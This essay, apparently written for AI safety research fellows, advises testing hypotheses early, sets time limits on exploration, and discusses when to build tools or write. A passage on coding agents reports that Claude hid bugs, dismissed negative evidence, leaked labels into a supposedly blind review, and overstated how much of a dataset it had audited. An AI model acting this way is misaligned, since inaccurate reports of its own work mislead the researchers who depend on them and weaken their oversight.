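The commenter is right that no number of failures can refute a claim like "some version of this can work". But a fellow only needs to test a specific prediction, such as "two passes of warmth training will raise this model's error rate by at least five points". A test can refute that within a day, and the fellow can decide in advance how many such failures justify moving on. Perez's reply makes false negatives seem less harmful, because someone who wrongly drops a good idea soon finds another. This is truer of a supervisor with a long list of ideas than of a newcomer with one assigned project, who should ask the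 mentor before giving it up.

### What coding agents changed

By 2026 fellows could hand much of the work of an early test to coding agents and run tests faster. The MATS fellow from the early 2026 cohort started by leaving experiments to run overnight, much as Perez recommends, but later realised that 32 GPUs for 30 minutes cost about the same as 2 GPUs for 8 hours, since both come to 16 GPU-hours. Shorter runs let a fellow look at a result and try the next idea several times a day. This only works for experiments that split into many parallel runs, and the fellow still has to think between rounds.

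Checking the agents' work became the harder part. The same fellow found that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote working code very quickly but hid bugs and dismissed negative evidence as noise. When asked to arrange a blind review of two datasets, it would put the name of the behaviour in the file name the reviewer saw. It would also report having audited a dataset after looking at less than a tenth of it. The fellow could supervise two agents on separate experiments, but with four agents, all the experiments had critical logical flaws.

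Later studies found similar problems when agents worked alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, and the papers' authors found their first hypotheses reasonable. But the agents rejected these hypotheses after small tests, often on artificial data. One agent, which was looking for a way to detect when a model's input is unlike its training data, dropped six approaches in the first fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which is the mistake Steinhardt warns about. The agents also began with their most ambitious hypothesis, so each unfair rejection left them with a weaker one. That order works badly when the test is too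 crude to judge the hypothesis fairly.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) compared 18 models over 153 runs on a narrower task, training a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. Most of the models had similar ideas and differed more in how they tested them. Weaker models rejected a whole family of methods after one run, or treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice missed out on the same useful method because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests three times, used eight runs only when the likely gain justified it, and retried failed ideas after changing other parts of the training recipe. Opus 5 set a new record with a setting it had earlier abandoned. The stronger models may have done better for other reasons as well, and two runs of the same model could get very different results.

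Many of the agents also measured the noise themselves before trusting a comparison. In 42 runs, they found that results varied much less when two recipes started from the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Sharing a seed let them detect smaller differences between recipes with the same amount of compute, and fellows can use this method too.

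## When to explore, build or write before testing

A fellow can test the core hypothesis first only if there is one, and many projects start with just a topic. In others, the fellow has to build something before any test is possible. Writing early can also help, since a draft shows which experiments are missing.

### Exploring before there is a hypothesis

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda divides a project into four stages. During *ideation* the researcher chooses a problem or gets one from a mentor. During *exploration* the researcher doesn't yet know which questions to ask, so the aim is to gain information. *Understanding* begins once there are specific hypotheses to test. *Distillation* begins when the researcher is fairly convinced of the answers and can reduce them to a few claims, with enough evidence to persuade a sceptic. Researchers often go back a stage, for example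 when an odd result shows that a hypothesis made no sense.

"What changes in a language model when it learns to chat?" is a question for exploration. A hypothesis for the next stage might be that chat models store a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the user's turn. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck early because they are exploring but believe they should be testing. They expect to have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they don't. In his experience, working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project.

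Telling a fellow at this stage to test the core hypothesis first can do harm if they make one up just to have something to test. They can still check the assumption that makes the area interesting. For example, someone curious about chat training could use a few dozen prompts to compare a model before and after the training, and pick another model if the two versions hardly differ. The fellow should also keep asking how much they are learning per hour. Nanda would try a different approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously consider a different project after two days.

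Exploration also calls for a different kind of experiment. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes, who worked with the theorist John Wentworth in the second MATS cohort, recommend experiments that give a "firehose" of information over those that produce only a yes or no. This is nearly the opposite of looking for a decisive experiment, but it makes sense when a researcher doesn't yet have a hypothesis to test. For example, reading a hundred transcripts may suggest a question, even though it won't settle one.

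A MATS project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin shows how exploring can lead to a test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives a simplified account of it. Venhoff and Arcuschin wanted to know what a model learns when it is trained to reason at length. They took text written by a reasoning model and measured, token by token, how far that model's predictions differed from those of the base model, the version without that training. Large differences were rare, and the main ones came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the model goes back over its work. When the base model continued from "Wait", it was also decent at going back over its work.

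This led them to hypothesize that the base model already has the skill but is bad at identifying when to use it. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They probably could not have written down that hypothesis on the first day.

### How long to explore

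Team Shard, a MATS stream under Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, spent about 5 of its 12 weeks in early 2026 exploring, running small de-risking experiments and looking for a project that excited the fellows. One fellow thought this was unusual and had the impression that most MATS teams spend 0 to 2 weeks looking at one or two projects. LASR allows one week for exploration.

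Five weeks of exploring and four of writing leave three of the 12 for the main experiments. The Team Shard fellow could do this because of the extension, and submitted a paper with a coauthor after the main programme had ended. At Pivotal, the same plan would leave no time for the main experiments. The Team Shard fellows also had just under an hour every Thursday to go through the week's experiments with their mentors, and sometimes learned that a full day's work could never have worked.

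By December 2025, Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind had set a time limit on exploration. Researchers there follow their curiosity for a set period, ideally two weeks, and stop every few days to ask whether they have found anything. At the end they look for a *proxy task*, an objective test of whether the insight is true and useful. The hybrid model was one such task. If they can't find one, the team recommends moving on, or extending the period once at most, with a new limit. For early-stage researchers, the team often suggests a tighter version in which they choose a provisional task at the start, explore it for a few days, and then keep or change it.

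The team learned this from its own mistake. As Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, it spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. For the first half of the year, it tried to improve the technique's scores for reconstructing that activity, and Nanda doesn't think he learned much. He learned more once the team asked what the technique was good for. It was useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

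Two weeks would have been too short for another MATS project, which Christina Lu led under Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. It began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The team tried things for a month or two before it stumbled on a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to that character. It then had something to test, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind accepts that looking for a task at the outset might have led nowhere. It attributes Lindsey's success to excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is a high chance of finding something interesting, and expects many readers to have neither. A fellow whose mentor has both can reasonably explore for longer.

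David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, replied to Nanda with a broader argument in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). His main example is Galileo, who had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky and discovered the moons of Jupiter. When a reader objected that Galileo was already trying to answer some of the deepest questions of his time, Bau agreed and revised the text. His argument is a good reason to choose a question with no immediate use, but it is about long-term science and doesn't help a fellow decide whether to explore for two weeks or five.

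Short time limits also have a drawback, because each new direction needs its own reading, data and code. Nanda warns that people who constantly switch without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. He thinks some researchers need to be told to move on sooner, while others never commit to anything because they are waiting for a perfect opportunity.

Lawrence Chan describes a similar pair of mistakes in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* (2023). Some newcomers read a few papers, spend months planning an ambitious project, and then find that the methods they meant to combine don't work as well as they expected. Others trust only experimental results and won't form any view of why a method works, so they search almost blindly and make small improvements to whatever is popular. Chan admits to both mistakes but wrote the post to warn against excessive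 planning, which seemed far more common among people interested in AI safety. By December 2024 Chan no longer actively recommended the post, partly because the field had become much more empirical. A fellow in 2026, with coding agents that can run experiments all day, may be more likely to think too little about the results than to plan for too long.

### When to build first

Hughes and Perez move from quick notebook work (de-risk mode) to engineered code (extended project mode) once an early experiment has worked and the next stage needs a lot of compute or several people. Rewriting the notebook as structured code also helps check the early result, because it often exposes bugs caused by running pieces of code out of order.

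How long to stay in de-risk mode depends on the research. Perez's figure of 75% covers all his work, which includes trying out many ideas, so a fellow with one project may need to switch sooner. In a comment on the post, Nanda says interpretability projects often stay in de-risk mode almost throughout, since an experiment may take minutes or seconds. A LASR team may want proper code earlier than a fellow working alone, because three or four people have to share it.

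Hughes and Perez accept that some projects start in extended mode, for example because they need significant infrastructure or somebody has already de-risked the idea. When the intended result is a benchmark or a tool, building it is the research, but the project still has a core hypothesis. For a benchmark, the hypothesis might be that it measures something existing ones miss. The fellow can write twenty questions by hand and try them on three models before writing a thousand. For a tool, an early test may be finding two researchers who would use it. Google DeepMind welcomes new infrastructure and datasets, but only once researchers have identified the problem these would solve.

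Sometimes a fellow can't test anything without a pipeline, in which case Chan suggests replacing the difficult parts that aren't in doubt. For example, researchers studying a procedure in which language models debate each other can have people play the models, to estimate roughly how well the procedure could work at best. They can also prompt an existing model instead of training one. If the training itself is in doubt, the fellow has to build something, but it can be small. A commenter on Hughes and Perez's post often gets a signal within minutes by training a billion-parameter model on one GPU with the simplest possible code.

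Fellows should also test the components they borrow from other people's work. Prompted by impressive papers from well-known professors, Chan spent several months on a project that used Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to estimate the uncertainty in their predictions. The project failed. A few months later, an engineer found that many of these algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often failed on four-dimensional toy problems.

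Much of the infrastructure a fellow needs already exists. Hughes and Perez published a library for querying and fine-tuning models, and a project template that many of Perez's fellows copy before they start. They also recommend Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for running evaluations. Adopting tools like these on the first day takes little time away from testing.

A fellow who builds a new tool early has to build it before knowing exactly what it should do. Suppose the fellow has 20 working days for experiments, and a crude test of the hypothesis takes five days and has a 40% chance of passing. A tool takes one eight-hour day to build and would save an hour a day in the full experiments, but it is useless if the hypothesis fails. Whether the fellow builds it before or after the test, it can be used for at most 14 days. Building it before the test loses 2.4 hours on average,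 because it takes eight hours and saves an expected 5.6 (40% of 14). Building it only after a pass gains 2.4 hours on average, which is 40% of the six hours it saves after subtracting build time.

A tool that takes an hour to build is worth building in either case, and coding agents can now build many tools that quickly. The Team Shard fellow had Claude write a small program that displayed conversation files in a readable form, which led the fellow to read the training data.

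### When to write first

Nanda values writing partly because it works as a test. He says people often don't really understand their project until they write it up, and that drafting reveals holes in the argument and missing experiments. He recommends starting a month before the deadline, which is around week eight of a 12-week programme. The fellow should have tested the core hypothesis well before then, so Nanda's advice is not a reason to write before testing.

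In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda recommends that researchers start by listing what they have learned, showing the list to someone else if possible, and considering how comfortable they would be defending it. He also wants them to verify at least 75% of the experiments worth mentioning before they start on the paper. Both steps require researchers to have results already.

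The writing needed in the first week is much shorter. Hughes and Perez recommend a plan that gives the motivation, the goals and every experiment the researchers can think of, so that their peers can criticise it. For a fellowship, one page is probably enough, and Nanda typically wouldn't spend more than a few hours on a plan. Hughes and Perez's teams also keep a running log with a page for each experiment, where they put figures and rough thoughts. The log can be messy, and it later helps them prepare slides for the mentor and write the paper. A fellow can abandon a plan or log a failure without losing much work, but abandoning a paper is harder after two weeks of polishing it.

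Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who works on machine learning, writes a paper's best-case conclusion before doing the research. In *How to win a best paper award* (2026), he describes imagining that every experiment turns out exactly as he wants and asking what he could then say. If he could only restate the results, he drops the project. This might take an hour, and it tests whether the hypothesis would matter if it were true, which an experiment can't show. Once he has started a project, Carlini follows the usual advice and begins with the part most likely to fail.

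### Governance and theory projects

Governance projects often have no experiment to run, so the early test may be to show someone an outline. A governance researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute advised newcomers to write down at least ten ideas, ask somebody senior to pick the best few, and notice when people are genuinely interested. The researcher's most successful paper grew out of a remark in a meeting where colleagues were giving updates on their work. Some AI scientists had argued that publishing a language model openly helps people defend against its misuse, much as publishing a software flaw pushes the maker to fix it. The researcher told the meeting that they doubted anyone could fix AI misuse so easily. One colleague called this an original point, and another became a coauthor.

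This kind of test also gives wrong results. The same researcher's later idea about giving people controlled access to AI models got a lukewarm response until there was a draft to read. A commenter objected that the approach rewards work that senior people like. The commenter thought physicists could have discovered much of quantum computing far sooner if advisers hadn't steered young researchers away from the foundations of quantum mechanics.

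A reader's interest is also weak evidence that the claim is true. The fellow can test the claim by looking for counterexamples. If a policy brief depends on the claim that companies report accidents only when the law forces them to, an afternoon of searching for voluntary reports could refute it.

In theoretical work, Chan counts a proof as contact with reality if the formalism is detailed enough to yield new, nontrivial theorems. Inventing a formalism is not enough, because the idea has to be able to turn out wrong. Before attempting a proof, a fellow can ask for a concrete example. Garrett and colleagues wanted a better version of information theory until the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how it would help to solve alignment, and they had no good example. They had already dropped a plan for defining intuitive concepts such as roundness after reading a probability textbook and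 talking to Turner. Wentworth had called that plan the best he had heard yet, but they explain in a footnote that it was among the first he had looked at in their cohort and that the others were even worse.

### When a fellow needs a paper

An early test is useful only if the fellow is willing to stop when it fails, and fellows have good reasons to continue. The Team Shard fellow thought that a good paper and a mentor's reference would improve a newcomer's job prospects more than almost anything else in the programme. LASR expects a paper from every team. In week six, a fellow may prefer an uninteresting project that will certainly produce a paper to a new idea that may produce nothing.

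The same pressure affects the choice of question. Nanda warns that people who aim at a conference from the start may choose questions that look good over important ones, and evidence that reviewers will like over evidence that would establish the truth. He admits that the career incentives are real and that he is in a position to ignore them. He advises beginners to choose projects whose story will be obvious, such as showing that a new method beats the best existing one on a particular measure. This advice is sensible for a first paper, but it favours safe questions. Carlini is stricter and tells researchers not to aim at a conference paper at all, though he concedes that marginal, boring papers are more likely to be accepted.

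Carlini starts about five times as many papers as he finishes, and would abandon one that was 90% complete for something far more important. Few fellows could do this in nine weeks. Carlini also warns that new ideas always sound more exciting than the one a researcher has been working on for months. Fellows may instead stay with failing ideas too long. Chan thinks newcomers do this because they believe good ideas are scarcer than they are, and once spent a month on a language model design partly for lack of other ideas.

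Failed directions are discouraging even when the fellow was right to drop them. Some of the seven MATS mentors interviewed about their 2022 fellows said that many lost heart after one or two directions failed, while the most promising stayed curious without a clear direction. Chan later gave motivation as another reason to test early, since most researchers need to produce something concrete, however small, to keep going. A quick test gives them a concrete result even if the hypothesis fails, and a failure is less disappointing after two days than after five weeks.

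A failed project can still be useful to a fellow. Carlini suggests turning a disappointing project into a workshop paper or a blog post. Nanda has had only positive reactions to publishing negative interpretability results and thinks well of researchers who do it carefully, but he says many reviewers value such results less. Before running the first test, a fellow can ask the mentor whether a well-supported negative result would be enough for a good reference.
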